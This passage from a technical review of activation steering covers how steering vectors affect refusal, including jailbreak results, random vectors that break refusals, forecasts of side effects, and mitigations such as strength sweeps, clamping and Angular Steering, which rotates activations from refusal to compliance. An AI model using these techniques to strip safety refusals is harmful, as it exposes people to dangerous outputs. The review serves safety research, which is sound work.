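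As evidence, the researchers took 125 harmful answers written by another model and measured the KL divergence between the steered and unsteered models' predictions at each token. The divergence was largest over the first few tokens, especially for harmful requests, and then leveled off. This fits the explanation but doesn't establish it. After a few words of a fixed answer, the text itself strongly limits what can come next, so many vectors might produce the same curve, including ones that don't affect refusal. Random vectors of equal length would be a useful control. A more direct test would be to generate the first few tokens without steering, add the vector only afterwards, and see whether refusal recovers.

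### Steering against over-refusal

Developers may want to steer a model because it refuses too much. In *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?*, Goyal and Daumé tested whether steering can reduce these refusals without making the model less safe. They call a method specific if it changes only the intended behavior. General specificity means that unrelated abilities survive, measured here by fluency and scores on MMLU and GSM8K. Control specificity means that a closely related behavior survives, here the refusal of plain harmful requests. Robust specificity means that this related behavior also survives when the prompts change, here by adding a jailbreak.

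They compared five methods on four models. One adds a mean-difference vector, and three add vectors found by training. The fifth computes a direction for false refusals, removes part of its overlap with true refusals, and erases the resulting direction from the activations. For the four methods that add vectors, they included harmful requests paired with refusals among the examples to imitate, to preserve proper refusals. They chose the steering strength that best separated harmful requests from harmless ones that sound harmful.

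The final test used 100 harmful requests, each combined with 25 jailbreaks that people had shared online. The table gives the unsteered rate in each column, followed by the range of changes in points across the five methods. An answer counts as safe if the classifier Llama Guard 2 does not label it harmful.

| Model | Harmless-but-suspicious requests answered | Safe answers to plain harmful requests | Safe answers under jailbreaks |
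|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 84% (+4 to +10) | 97% (−10 to +1) | 55% (−30 to −19) |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 84% (+4 to +10) | 88% (−3 to +5) | 60% (−18 to −5) |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 68% (+16 to +32) | 95% (−8 to +1) | 92% (−15 to −8) |
| Gemma 2 2B | 63% (+9 to +18) | 92% (+4) | 60% (−16 to −10) |

All the methods reduced false refusals on these requests, and most kept refusal of plain harmful requests close to its original level. Under jailbreaks, safety fell in all 20 combinations of model and method. The extra training examples for preserving refusal barely helped, since vectors made without them gave similar results. General ability mostly held up, with one clear exception: a trained vector cost the Qwen model 29 points on MMLU. (With 500 questions per test, the smaller changes of a few points are too uncertain to interpret.)

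Goyal and Daumé found the same pattern when they tried to reduce invented facts by steering models to rely on a supplied text over their own memory. The steered models answered about as well as before when given no text, but their accuracy fell by 10 to 25 points when the text was on a related topic and didn't contain the answer.

### Why jailbreaks expose the damage

A simple model of refusal can explain many of these results. Suppose that a language model computes a harmfulness score for each request and refuses if the score is above zero, and that steering shifts every score by the same amount. The numbers below are invented.

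| Request | Score without steering | Vector that lowers scores by 2 | Vector that raises scores by 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful, plain | 5: refuses | 3: refuses | 7: refuses |
| Harmful, with a jailbreak | 1: refuses | −1: answers | 3: refuses |
| Harmless but suspicious | −1: answers | −3: answers | 1: refuses |
| Harmless, ordinary | −5: answers | −7: answers | −3: answers |

Steering changes whether the model refuses only for requests near the threshold between refusing and answering. A jailbreak moves a harmful request close to that threshold, and then a vector too weak to affect plain harmful requests is enough to make the model answer. Goyal and Daumé found some direct evidence that jailbreaks move requests this way. In their plots of Qwen's activations, harmful requests with jailbreaks lay much closer to harmless requests than plain harmful requests did.

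*Steering Externalities* looked for the second step, a shift of harmful requests toward harmless ones under steering. In a two-dimensional plot of one late layer of Llama 3, about 61% of harmful requests crossed to the harmless side with the compliance vector and 58% with the JSON vector. But the model's refusal rate, as measured by the larger judge, fell from 86% to 30% with the compliance vector and only to 83% with the JSON vector. Crossing to the harmless side of the plot therefore can't be what determines whether the model refuses. The plotting method also distorts distances, and the researchers treat the plot as an illustration.

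In Li and Kasneci's test of Llama 3.1 8B, adding and subtracting the same vectors both increased compliance with harmful requests. This contradicts the threshold model, because moving a single score in opposite directions can't increase compliance both times. Llama may use several partly independent signals to refuse, or a strong push in either direction may disrupt its recognition of harm.

### Vectors that strengthen refusal

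In the audit by Li and colleagues, some vectors made jailbreaks less effective. Steering the Qwen models with the vector for opposing LGBTQ rights lowered harmful compliance but sharply increased refusals of harmless requests. The "Self-Awareness" vector raised harmful compliance and reduced refusals of harmless requests. As the threshold model predicts, the vectors changed how willing the models were to answer in general, rather than how well they told harmful requests from harmless ones.

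Li and Kasneci's follow-up found a much smaller increase in false refusals. At multipliers of −1 and 1, false refusals of ordinary Alpaca instructions rose by at most 2 points. On the safe but suspicious-sounding prompts in XSTest, the largest rise was 6 points, when they subtracted the corrigibility vector from Llama 3.1 8B. The effect was larger on these prompts, as the threshold model predicts, so a test with only ordinary instructions would understate the increase.

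A vector can also affect refusal when developers use it only during training. Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*, fine-tuned three models on data that encourages sycophancy or invented facts, and added a vector for the same trait during the fine-tuning. Because the vector supplies the trait, training changes the weights less to produce it, and the developer removes the vector before use. With the strongest vector for invented facts, the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model complied with 4.4% of harmful requests on HarmBench, compared with 72.3% after the same fine-tuning without a vector. MMLU scores and coherence barely changed.

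Much of that difference may come from protection against the training data, which seems to have weakened refusal on its own. The sycophancy vector had smaller effects, and their direction varied by benchmark. In the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, harmful compliance stayed at 48% on HarmBench, while a second benchmark's harm score fell from 67% to 61% and compliance with the unsafe prompts in XSTest rose from 42% to 59%. These are single runs, so some of the variation may be noise, but a study using only one of these benchmarks could have found that safety improved, worsened or stayed the same, depending on the benchmark. Tang and colleagues also didn't report refusals of harmless requests, so it is unclear whether the models that answered fewer harmful requests had become safer or just more reluctant to answer requests in general.

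## Forecasting which behaviors will shift

Researchers steered models and then tested them to find the side effects described so far. With a forecast made before steering, they would know which behaviors to test first and which vectors to avoid. Current forecasting methods do clearly better than chance but miss most of the large side effects.

### Measuring 67 behaviors at once

The most detailed data come from *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*. The researchers listed 67 behaviors, such as asking clarifying questions and inserting humor, and made a mean-difference vector for each from about 50 pairs of prompts. They steered each model only with the vectors that reliably changed their target behavior, which left 52 for Gemma 3 4B, 52 for Gemma 3 12B and 47 for Qwen2.5 7B. An LLM judge, Gemma 4 31B, scored every answer on all 67 behaviors, nearly always on a scale from 1 to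 4.

The results form a cross-effect matrix, with a row for each steering vector and a column for each behavior. For each entry, the researchers used 96 prompts, 16 from each of six sets. The model answered every prompt four times at each of five strengths, and the researchers fitted a straight line to the 20 scores s:

slope = Σ (α − average α)(s − average s) ÷ Σ (α − average α)²

The entry is the average of the 96 slopes. The side effect, in points, is this average times the width of the range of strengths. If a behavior's score rises steadily from 2.0 at a strength of −0.02 to 2.4 at 0.02, the slope is 10 and the side effect is 0.04 × 10 = 0.4 points.

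The researchers made each vector's range of steering strengths as wide as they could without any sampled answer becoming repetitive or rising more than 20% in perplexity. Broken text therefore explains little of what they found. The limits were 0.008 to 0.1 of the activation norm in the Gemma models and 0.3 to 0.8 in Qwen, so the sizes of side effects are not comparable across models.

A matrix this large needs a correction for multiple tests. Gemma 3 4B had 3,432 pairs of a vector and an untargeted behavior, and at the usual 5% threshold about 172 of them would look significant even if steering had no side effects. The researchers used the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which sorts the m p-values from smallest to largest and accepts the first k, where k is the largest number for which

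p(k) ≤ 0.05 × k / m

This keeps the expected share of false findings among the accepted pairs at or below 5%. In Gemma 3 4B, it accepted 1,124 pairs, so about 56 of them may be false.

As a control, the researchers steered with a random direction at 7.5 times the usual strength. This changed the scores by only about 0.007 points, which is practically zero, since the main experiment could not reliably detect effects below 0.10 to 0.12 points. However, the control covered only six cases with one random seed.

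### Common side effects with one dominant pattern

| | Gemma 3 4B | Gemma 3 12B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs with a significant side effect | 33% | 49% | 50% |
| Median size of these effects (points) | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Share of them above half a point | 7% | 23% | 22% |
| Variance explained by the main pattern | 64% | 64% | 65% |

A typical vector changed 22 to 33 other behaviors, depending on the model. In Gemma 3 4B, the vector for initiative (offering suggestions the user did not ask for) changed 36, and the vector for detecting harmful intent changed nine. The largest effect in that model came from a vector for clear explanations of policies, which raised initiative by 1.09 points.

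Most of the variation in side effects runs along a single axis, from elaborate answers to terse ones. Vectors at one end make the model offer more examples, background and suggestions, while those at the other make its answers punchy and minimal. A vector's side effect on a behavior is approximately the product of two numbers, one for how strongly the vector pushes toward elaboration and one for how strongly the behavior responds to that push.

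The researchers' checks make it unlikely that the judge simply rewarded longer answers on many scales at once. Differences in length explained at most 19% of the variance in the matrix, and the pattern remained after they removed the statistical effect of length from the scores. In unsteered answers, the strongest pattern across the 67 scores explained only about 10% of the variance. Still, the more a vector lengthened answers, the more it pushed them toward elaboration, with a correlation of at least 0.93 in every model. A change in average answer length is therefore a good early sign that many other behaviors have shifted.

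Answer length predicts changes in safety behaviors less well than changes in behavior overall. In the Gemma models, the main pattern accounted for a little over 40% of the squared effects on four core safety behaviors, compared with about 70% across all behaviors. In Qwen, the share for the safety behaviors was 60%.

A smaller experiment with another model found a different shared pattern. *Behavioral Steering in a 35B MoE Language Model via SAE-Decoded Probe Vectors* (2026) tested five vectors for traits of an AI agent, such as persistence and tool use. All five mainly made the model act more autonomously and defer less to the user. The vectors for persistence and risk calibration changed autonomy by 1.29 standard deviations but their target traits by only 0.52 and 0.40.

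### Asymmetric side effects

The side effects of steering often aren't symmetric. In Gemma 3 4B, steering toward thoroughness made the model disclose more uncertainty, but steering toward disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough. Perhaps a thorough answer includes doubts along with everything else, while an answer that focuses on doubts covers less. The cosine between two steering vectors is commonly used to predict whether they will have similar effects, but it can't capture this asymmetry because it is the same in both directions.

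In 18% to 26% of the pairs of behaviors that significantly affected each other, the two effects had opposite signs. This is unlikely to be due to chance, because when the researchers split the prompts randomly in half, both effects kept their signs in both halves at least 95% of the time.

Cosine is symmetric, so a forecast based only on it must predict the same sign for both effects in a pair. When the two effects have opposite signs, the forecast gets one of them wrong. If 18% of pairs have opposite signs and the forecast gets every other pair right, it would be wrong on 9% of all effects. If 26% have opposite signs, it would be wrong on 13%. A forecast based only on cosine could therefore still predict the sign correctly for 87% to 91% of these effects.

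In practice, cosine did much worse than that limit. A line fitted to predict side effects from cosine explained 6% of the variance in Gemma 3 4B, 1% in Gemma 3 12B and 19% in Qwen when tested on behaviors left out of the fit. Whitening rescales the activation space so that directions with a lot of natural variation count for less. It raised the Gemma figures to 22% and 23% but lowered Qwen's. Most of cosine's failure must have a cause other than asymmetry, probably what later layers do with the added vector.

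*What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion after steering models toward two personality traits at once. Traits with very similar vectors sometimes worked against each other. When the two traits were dissimilar, the model's default behavior sometimes overrode one of them.

Cosine is more informative when two vectors nearly coincide. *Steering Follows Geometry, Not Labels* (2026) studied emotion vectors in a speech model and built each vector twice, from different halves of a group of ten speakers. The two anger vectors had a cosine of 0.65, only slightly higher than the 0.60 between anger and surprise. The two sadness vectors had a cosine 0.58 higher than the one between sadness and the nearest other emotion. Steering toward sadness reached its target, while steering toward emotions with gaps of 0.01 to 0.05 missed. Using separate speakers was important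 because about a third of the apparent similarity between emotions came from shared voices.

Even a high cosine similarity between two vectors doesn't give the size of a side effect. In *PERSONA* (2026), the vectors for nervousness and carelessness had a similarity of 0.60. Steering toward nervousness also made the model more careless, as the similarity would suggest, but carelessness increased much less than nervousness did.

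### Forecasting from unsteered text

Instead of comparing two steering vectors, the method in *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* estimates what the added vector becomes a few layers later. It then compares the result with the activations that normally accompany the other behavior. It takes four steps:

1. Generate between 1,288 and 2,039 answers without steering. Record the activations at the layer where the vector will go in and at another layer four or five layers later, and have the judge score each answer on all 67 behaviors.
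2. For each behavior, train a linear probe, a direction r in the later layer that predicts the behavior's score from the activation there.
3. Fit a matrix W, called the propagation map, that predicts the later activation from the earlier one. The researchers use ridge regression, which is ordinary linear regression with a penalty on large coefficients.
4. Multiply the steering vector v by the map and compare it with the probe:

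forecast for behavior B when steering toward A = (W × v of A) · r of B

A positive result means that B should increase, and a negative one that it should decrease.

The map can reverse a forecast, as a made-up example with two dimensions shows. Suppose v is (1, 0), the probe for B is (−0.2, 0.8), and the layers in between turn v into (0.9, 0.3). The dot product of v and the probe is −0.2, so without the map the forecast is that B should decrease. With the map, the dot product is 0.9 × (−0.2) + 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.06, so B should increase slightly.

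The formula also allows asymmetry. It forecasts the effect of steering A on B from A's steering vector and B's probe, and the effect of steering B on A from B's steering vector and A's probe. The two forecasts share no vectors, so they can have opposite signs. The method can also forecast changes in a behavior that has a probe but no working steering vector.

### How accurate the forecasts are

The researchers tested the method on vectors whose side effects they had not used to fit it. For each vector, they ranked the other behaviors from largest decrease to largest increase and compared the predicted ranking with the measured one. The table shows the average rank correlation, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect match. The table includes only the 37 to 46 behaviors per model that the probes could recognize well.

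| Method | Gemma 3 4B | Gemma 3 12B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine | 0.15 | 0.14 | 0.28 |
| Cosine after whitening | 0.24 | 0.27 | 0.25 |
| Probe without the map | 0.29 | 0.34 | 0.25 |
| Probe with the map | 0.35 | 0.39 | 0.35 |
| Copying the most similar vector already measured | 0.47 | 0.52 | 0.52 |
| Ceiling set by measurement noise | 0.83 | 0.89 | 0.91 |

The full method beat every other forecast that needs no steering but fell far below the ceiling. The probes cause most of the gap. When the researchers replaced the map's estimate with the actual change in activations under steering, the correlation rose only in Gemma 3 12B, to 0.45. With all 67 behaviors included, the full method scored between 0.22 and 0.30, and in Gemma 3 12B it did slightly worse than the probe without the map.

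The headline result is that, among the tenth of pairs with the largest predicted effects, the method correctly predicted whether the behavior would increase or decrease in 68%, 78% and 71% of cases. Always guessing the more common direction was right 50% to 58% of the time. But plain cosine scored 66%, 75% and 67%, which is not statistically distinguishable from the full method. The evidence that the new method beats cosine therefore comes from the rank correlations and from its ability to cover behaviors that have no steering vector.

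For a safety check, missing a side effect matters as much as getting its direction wrong. That top tenth of predictions included only 18% to 23% of the largest measured side effects, though it gave the right direction for at least 90% of those it included. Flagging half of all pairs would catch 62% to 69% of the largest effects.

The size of a side effect depends mostly on which behavior is measured, since some behaviors change under almost any vector. Choosing the five behaviors that usually change most identified large effects better than the forecast did. Between 42% and 54% of those choices were among the largest effects, compared with 25% to 34% of the forecast's top five. Identifying those five behaviors requires measuring the matrix first, which took about 128,000 steered answers and roughly 200 GPU-hours per model. This may be worthwhile for a model in long-term use, because the matrix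 also makes it possible to copy the results of the most similar vector. Adding the forecast to the copied results improved them a little further.

The map can also rank candidate vectors by their total side effects. Every v has a length of 1, so a longer W × v means more of the push remains in later layers. This length had a rank correlation of 0.51 to 0.79 with the total measured change. Part of that correlation is due to differences in steering strength. After a correction for strength, it was 0.27 in Gemma 3 4B and about 0.6 in the other two models.

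All these figures depend on an LLM judge. A second judge from another model family mostly agreed with it. But when one of the researchers rated answers for 15 behaviors without seeing the judge's scores, the ratings met the agreement target for only four of them. The forecasts also have not been tested on jailbreaks or on models larger than 12 billion parameters.

### Screening SAE features

In *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects*, Duan (2026) measured two properties of 300 SAE features in each of four models, from Pythia 70M to Llama 3.1 8B. The first was whether a feature changed the model's output consistently across contexts. The second was how many SAE features in a later layer changed along with it, relative to the size of the feature's effect on the output.

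Duan then predicted both measures from properties that can be calculated without steering. They include how crowded the feature's surroundings are with similar directions, how often it is active together with other features, and how widely its direction affects the probabilities of the next token. Adding a feature's direction d changes a later feature by approximately

change ≈ α × (sensitivity of the later feature to each dimension of the activation) · d

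If d points partly along the sensitivities of many later features, all of them change. A crowded neighborhood makes this more likely.

Duan tested the predictions by ranking features that had not been used to fit them, then steering with the best and worst in new contexts. In GPT-2 small, the features predicted to be clean were more consistent and disturbed fewer other features. They were reliably better only on consistency in Pythia and only on disturbance in Llama, while in Gemma 2 2B they showed only a partial benefit on disturbance. The most useful property for prediction also differed between models, so the screening requires separate measurements for each model.

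Duan used a coefficient of 1 at a single token. This is a weak push in the middle of Llama 3.1 8B, about 0.06 times the activation norm, which Louapre measured at about 16. Changes in later features are also only indirect evidence of changes in behavior.

### Does overlap with the refusal direction predict weaker refusal?

Three groups of researchers seem to disagree about whether the cosine between a steering vector and the refusal direction shows that the vector is dangerous. They tested different vectors at different strengths and measured different outcomes.

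| Study | Vectors | Strength | Outcome | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | Nine mean-difference vectors per model for traits such as sycophancy | Multipliers up to 1.5, not related to the activation norm | Share of 100 harmful requests answered, with and without jailbreaks | Cosine strongly predictive in most tests |
| *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* | 46 to 51 mean-difference vectors per model, mostly for working habits such as thoroughness | At most 0.1 of the norm in Gemma and 0.8 in Qwen | Judge's score for refusing or heavily hedging, averaged over 96 prompts | No positive correlation |
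| Korznikov and colleagues | 1,000 random vectors or SAE features | 1.5 to 2 times the norm in the main test of the 2025 preprint, lower in the 2026 version | Share of 100 harmful requests answered | Vectors almost perpendicular to the refusal direction still broke refusals |

If a vector's cosine with the refusal direction predicted refusal in the forecasting study, vectors with a higher cosine would raise the refusal score more, and the correlation would be positive. The correlations were −0.22, −0.13 and −0.11, and the upper limits of their 95% confidence intervals were 0.06, 0.15 and 0.19. These results rule out even a moderately useful predictor under the study's conditions.

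However, those conditions made a relationship hard to detect. Only 16 of the 96 prompts were borderline harmful, and the others gave the model little reason to refuse. If a vector changes refusal only on those 16, averaging over all the prompts shrinks the effect to a sixth, while the other 80 still add noise. The score also counts heavy hedging as refusal, so a vector that makes answers more elaborate could raise the score without making the model less willing to help. The result therefore doesn't contradict the strong relationship that Li and colleagues measured on plainly harmful requests. Their traits also fell into two groups with clearly different cosines, and everyday working habits may not divide that way.

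Random vectors can break refusals even though they almost never lie near the refusal direction. In 4,096 dimensions, fewer than one random vector in 1,000 has a cosine below −0.05 with any given direction. Yet 387 of 1,000 random vectors broke at least five refusals in Llama. By comparison, *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models* (2026) found cosines of −0.18 and −0.28 between a persona vector and the refusal direction in two models, while its random vectors stayed within 0.05 of zero.

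But even a small overlap matters if the steering vector is large. A random vector with a cosine of −0.03 with the refusal direction, added at 0.75 of the activation norm, moves the activation against refusal by 0.75 × 0.03 = 0.0225 of the norm. A vector with a cosine of −0.28, added at 0.1 of the norm, moves it by nearly the same amount, 0.028. Small overlaps could explain some of the broken refusals, but probably not all of them. A vector that breaks refusals in one category of harm often fails in another, and a shift along one shared direction should weaken refusal more evenly across categories.

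A steering vector whose cosine with the refusal direction is near zero can still be unsafe for other reasons. *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models* (2026) found that even five directions together did not capture all of refusal in general contexts, which include refusals for reasons other than safety. *Safety Cost of Steering Vectors Is Separable and Reducible* (2026) reports that removing the refusal direction from steering vectors only slightly reduced the harm under jailbreaks in Qwen2.5 7B. Li and colleagues point out that later layers can also turn a push perpendicular to the refusal direction into one that affects refusal. The propagation map should detect some of this, but its forecasts for safety behaviors are weak so far, with rank correlations of 0.18 in Gemma 3 4B and 0.23 in Qwen on the four core safety behaviors.

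The evidence supports treating a clearly negative cosine with the refusal direction, especially at high steering strength, as a good reason to reject a vector or test it thoroughly. A cosine near zero is only weak evidence that the vector will leave refusal unchanged, so the vector still needs the usual refusal tests.

Two tests would settle much of the dispute. Researchers could run the working-habit vectors on plainly harmful requests to see whether the relationship found for traits such as sycophancy also holds for working habits. They could also check whether the random vectors with negative cosines to the refusal direction, out of the 1,000 tested, prevented more refusals than those with positive cosines. If both groups prevented about the same number, overlap with the refusal direction could not explain why random vectors weaken refusal.

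## Reducing damage by changing when and how strongly the vector is applied

Current forecasts miss most large side effects, so anyone who needs a particular vector has to expect some damage and try to limit it. The simplest remedies keep the vector v and the model's weights as they are and change only how strongly the vector acts on each token:

h′ = h + α(t)v

Here α(t) is the strength at token t, which plain steering keeps constant. These remedies can keep activations closer to normal, and some avoid steering text that doesn't need it, but none can remove an unwanted concept from v.

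### Finding the usable range

A strength sweep runs the same tests at several steering strengths to find the usable range, where the target behavior changes without marked damage. The numbers in this table are invented to show how to read a sweep.

| Strength (fraction of norm) | Target behavior (0–100) | Judged fluency (0–2) | Change in MMLU accuracy in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 1.90 | – |
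| 0.1 | 31 | 1.89 | 0.1 (−0.8 to 1.0) |
| 0.2 | 46 | 1.86 | −0.5 (−1.6 to 0.6) |
| 0.3 | 58 | 1.78 | −1.5 (−2.8 to −0.2) |
| 0.4 | 66 | 1.52 | −3.2 (−4.8 to −1.6) |
| 0.5 | 61 | 0.90 | −9.5 (−11.6 to −7.4) |

Suppose a researcher decides beforehand that fluency must stay above 90% of its unsteered level (1.71) and that MMLU accuracy must not fall by more than 3 points, even at the lower end of its interval. The best strength is then 0.3. Choosing by the target behavior alone would give 0.4, where the text is clearly worse. If the accuracy limit were 1 point, only 0.1 would pass. The measured loss at 0.2 is half a point, but the lower end of the interval is beyond the limit.

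Raj turned this into a fixed procedure:

1. Choose the layer by its effect on the target behavior. Raj tried every layer at coefficients of −1 and 1, then nine layers around the best one at nine coefficients from −2 to 2.
2. At that layer, measure how each coefficient changes accuracy on MMLU, ARC-Challenge (science questions) and HellaSwag (choosing the likeliest continuation of a text), and calculate the lower end of each 95% interval.
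3. Discard every coefficient for which any of the three lower ends falls below the permitted loss. From the rest, which always include zero, take the one that changes the target behavior most.
4. Freeze the layer and coefficient, and test them on new questions.

The last step matters because a sweep favors settings that scored well by chance on the questions used to choose them. The table shows how many of Raj's 56 combinations of model, behavior and direction got a nonzero coefficient, and how many of those passed again on new questions.

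| Permitted loss | Nonzero coefficient | Target effect confirmed | Loss within limit | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 24 | 23 | 9 | 9 |
| 3 points | 55 | 48 | 44 | 40 |
| 5 points | 56 | – | – | 43 |

The change in the target behavior carried over almost entirely, with its average going from 0.125 to 0.124. As Raj acknowledges, the failures at the 1-point limit may be due more to the size of the tests than to the vectors. If steering corrects 30 of 1,500 answers and makes 30 others wrong, accuracy stays the same. But the standard error is √60/1500, or 0.52 points, which puts the lower end of the confidence interval at −1.0. Testing against a 1-point limit therefore takes several thousand questions per benchmark.

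Raj's sweep scored the target behavior on questions with two options, but some of the chosen settings had different effects on open-ended answers. On a judge's scale from 0 to 4, sycophancy changed as intended, from 2.29 without steering to 1.35 when steered down and 2.77 when steered up. Invented facts scored 1.86 without steering and about 2.08 when steered in either direction, so steering against them slightly increased them. In 12 of 288 sets of answers, all from Llama 3.1 8B, at least one answer was still unfinished after 4,096 tokens. A sweep should therefore also test the kind of answers the model will write in use.

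Almost any way of steering less reduces the damage, including lowering α, so a more complicated method is worth using only if it does less damage than a constant vector tuned to change the target behavior by the same amount. Among the remedies discussed here, only some of the gates, which withhold the vector from prompts or tokens that don't seem to need it, have been compared with a constant vector tuned by a sweep. The rest have been compared with one or two fixed strengths, or mainly with the unsteered model.

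### Steering fewer tokens

Early-token steering applies the vector to the first W tokens and then stops:

α(t) = α if t ≤ W, and 0 afterwards

Steering only some token positions is as old as activation steering itself. *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering* (2023) added its vectors only at the front of the prompt. It found that steering later positions had a stronger effect, but steering the last one reliably broke the syntax. *Generation Collapse in Contrastive Activation Addition Steering* recommends steering early tokens as a practical way to avoid loops and cut-off answers.

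Bernoulli sparse steering, the method that Eshraghi and colleagues tested, instead draws a random number for each token and steers with probability p:

α(t) = α with probability p, and 0 otherwise

They also tested a version of early-token steering in which one random draw per text decides whether to steer its first 32 or 64 tokens. The table gives results for Gemma 2 2B. The last two columns show the average change in the probability that a classifier assigns to toxicity or fear.

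| Tokens steered | Share of tokens | Drop in toxicity | Rise in fear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 29% | 0.193 | 0.055 |
| Random | 49% | 0.237 | 0.108 |
| Random | 87% | 0.263 | 0.251 |
| First 32, in 90% of texts | 27% | 0.230 | 0.070 |
| First 64, in 90% of texts | 53% | 0.232 | 0.135 |

Steering fewer tokens weakens some effects more than others. Steering a random selection of just under half the tokens keeps 90% of the drop in toxicity that comes from steering 87% of them, but only 43% of the rise in fear. The difference is larger when only the first 32 tokens are steered. Dividing the figures for those tokens by 0.9 gives a rough estimate of the effect of steering the start of every text. Compared with steering nearly all tokens, toxicity would drop by as much (0.26), but fear would rise by less than a third as much (0.08). A reply that begins politely probably tends to stay polite,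 whereas a neutral text may need repeated steering to stay fearful.

Perplexity and repetition fall when the vector acts on fewer tokens. But Eshraghi and colleagues chose the steering strength α by testing a range of values with every token steered, then kept it fixed, so they didn't test whether a weaker push on all tokens would have worked as well. It might have, because Aparin and Gaintseva found that damage grows much faster than the angle of the push, which favors many small pushes over a few large ones. Eshraghi and colleagues also found that the best strength rises as the share of steered tokens falls, so the two settings can partly replace each other.

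Steering only the early tokens does little to protect refusal, because a model's first few words largely determine whether it refuses. Cao, Lou and colleagues applied the vector from insecure code only to the prompt and the first three tokens of the answer, and it still made models give harmful answers.

### Restoring the norm and clamping the projection

Adding a vector usually lengthens the activation. Norm restoration scales the result back to its original length:

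h″ = h′ × ‖h‖ / ‖h′‖

Clamping limits how far the activation can point along v, where v has length 1. The projection s = h′ · v measures this, and clamping moves s into a permitted range:

h″ = h′ + (ŝ − s)v, where ŝ is the value between the lower and upper limits that is closest to s

The upper limit prevents full-strength steering on tokens that already express the concept. When the vector is subtracted, a lower limit of zero stops the subtraction once the concept is gone, so the model isn't steered toward the opposite concept.

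Eshraghi and colleagues combined clamping and rescaling with a repetition penalty, which lowers the probability of words the model has already used. In Gemma 2 2B, steered against toxicity, the three measures reduced perplexity from about 82 to 30 and repetition to about a third. They were tested only together, so the contribution of each is unknown, and a repetition penalty would reduce loops by itself. Eshraghi and colleagues argue that the measures don't weaken the target effect because the same vector is added either way. But clamping and rescaling both change the shift in activations after the vector is added, so testing this claim requires measuring toxicity with and without all three measures.

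Norm restoration shrinks the model's original activation, and the loss grows with α. If the original activation has norm 100 and the push is at right angles to it, then with α = 50, rescaling reduces the original activation from 100 to 89 and the added part along v from 50 to 45. With α = 200, it reduces the original activation to 45 and the added part to 89. This fits Aparin and Gaintseva's result that, at large angles, perplexity rose more when they kept the norm fixed than when they let it grow. Norm restoration is therefore reasonable for moderate pushes, but it can increase the damage from strong ones.

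### Rotating activations in a plane

*Angular Steering* avoids the choice of α by setting an angle. It fixes a plane with two perpendicular directions of length 1. One, b₁, is the refusal direction, and the other, b₂, captures how the refusal direction varies between layers. The method takes the part of the activation that lies in this plane, here called q, and turns it to an angle θ:

h′ = h − q + ‖q‖(cos θ · b₁ + sin θ · b₂)

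At θ = 0°, the activation's component in the plane points toward refusal, and at θ = 180° it points away. The rotation doesn't change the activation's norm or its component outside the plane. An adaptive version rotates only activations with a positive projection on b₁.

The tests applied the adaptive version before every attention and MLP step in six models of 3 to 14 billion parameters, at 10-degree intervals around the circle. All six models moved from refusing to complying and back, though the effect was weak in Gemma 2 9B. Scores on six benchmarks mostly stayed close to the unsteered level. Each benchmark had only 100 questions, so with accuracy near 65%, one standard error is almost 5 points, and the tests could have missed moderate losses.

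In Qwen2.5 3B, scores on all the benchmarks fell at steering angles between about 160 and 280 degrees. *Angular Steering* attributes this to other concepts that overlap with the steering plane, and expects the problem to be worse in small models. Scores on math problems fell partly because the model often reached the right number but didn't present it in the required format.

Without the adaptive rule, Qwen2.5 3B and Llama 3.2 3B wrote incoherent text over a wide range of rotation angles. Llama produced refusal phrases in various languages and Qwen mainly in Chinese, although the prompts were in English. Rotation preserves activation norms, so preserving them doesn't guarantee coherent text. The adaptive version had lower and steadier perplexity, which suggests that much of the damage came from rotating activations that didn't need to be rotated.

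### Staying within normal activations

Vogels, Wong and colleagues (2025), in *In-Distribution Steering*, choose α separately for each token and layer. They collect activations from prompts on which the model already shows the target behavior, reduce them to a few dimensions, and apply the strongest push that still ends up among them:

α = the largest value for which d(h + αv) ≤ ε

The Mahalanobis distance d measures how unusual a point is, given how much the examples vary in each direction. For a point x, examples with mean μ and a matrix Σ of their variances and covariances:

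d(x) = √( (x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ) )

In one dimension, this distance is the number of standard deviations from the mean. The limit ε is the distance within which 95% of the examples lie. Squaring both sides gives a quadratic equation in α, so the method needs no search. If no value of α brings the activation within the limit, the method uses the value that comes closest.

Suppose the examples have a mean of 10 along v and a standard deviation of 2, and only that dimension counts. The limit is then 10 + 1.96 × 2 = 13.9. A token at 4 gets a push of 9.9, and a token at 12 gets 1.9, so every token ends up at the limit. With more dimensions, a token that is already unusual in other ways gets a smaller push.

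Vogels and colleagues tested six models with 1 to 9 billion parameters on three writing tasks. The score in the table is the share of unsuccessful answers that steering made successful, or a negative number if steering spoiled more answers than it fixed. Scores and perplexities are averages over the six models. The strengths are for Gemma 2 2B only, averaged over all layers and tokens.

| Task | Score: adaptive | Score: constant | Perplexity: adaptive | Perplexity: constant | Average strength: adaptive | Average strength: constant |
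|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short-term rewards | 0.52 | 0.05 | 3.9 | 3.6 | 0.33 | 0.08 |
| Invented facts | 0.25 | 0.06 | 4.5 | 4.2 | 0.21 | 0.08 |
| Answering harmful requests | 0.86 | 0.84 | 5.8 | 5.1 | 0.12 | 0.08 |

The constant vector is a weak baseline because Vogels and colleagues tried it only at coefficients of 1 (shown here) and 1.5, and in Gemma it acted much more weakly than the adaptive method on the first two tasks. On harmful requests, where the strengths were closest, the constant vector did almost as well and had lower perplexity. The results show that the adaptive rule finds a working strength without a sweep for each task, but not that it does less damage than a constant vector with the same effect. The writing tests also measured damage only by perplexity, which repetitive loops can lower.

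### Steering only some prompts

A gate switches the vector on only when it seems necessary. Lee, Padhi and colleagues (2024), in *Programming Refusal with Conditional Activation Steering*, wanted to make models refuse harmful requests without refusing everything else. Their method, CAST, adds a condition vector c, which represents a type of prompt:

α = α₀ if similarity(h, c) > θ, and 0 otherwise

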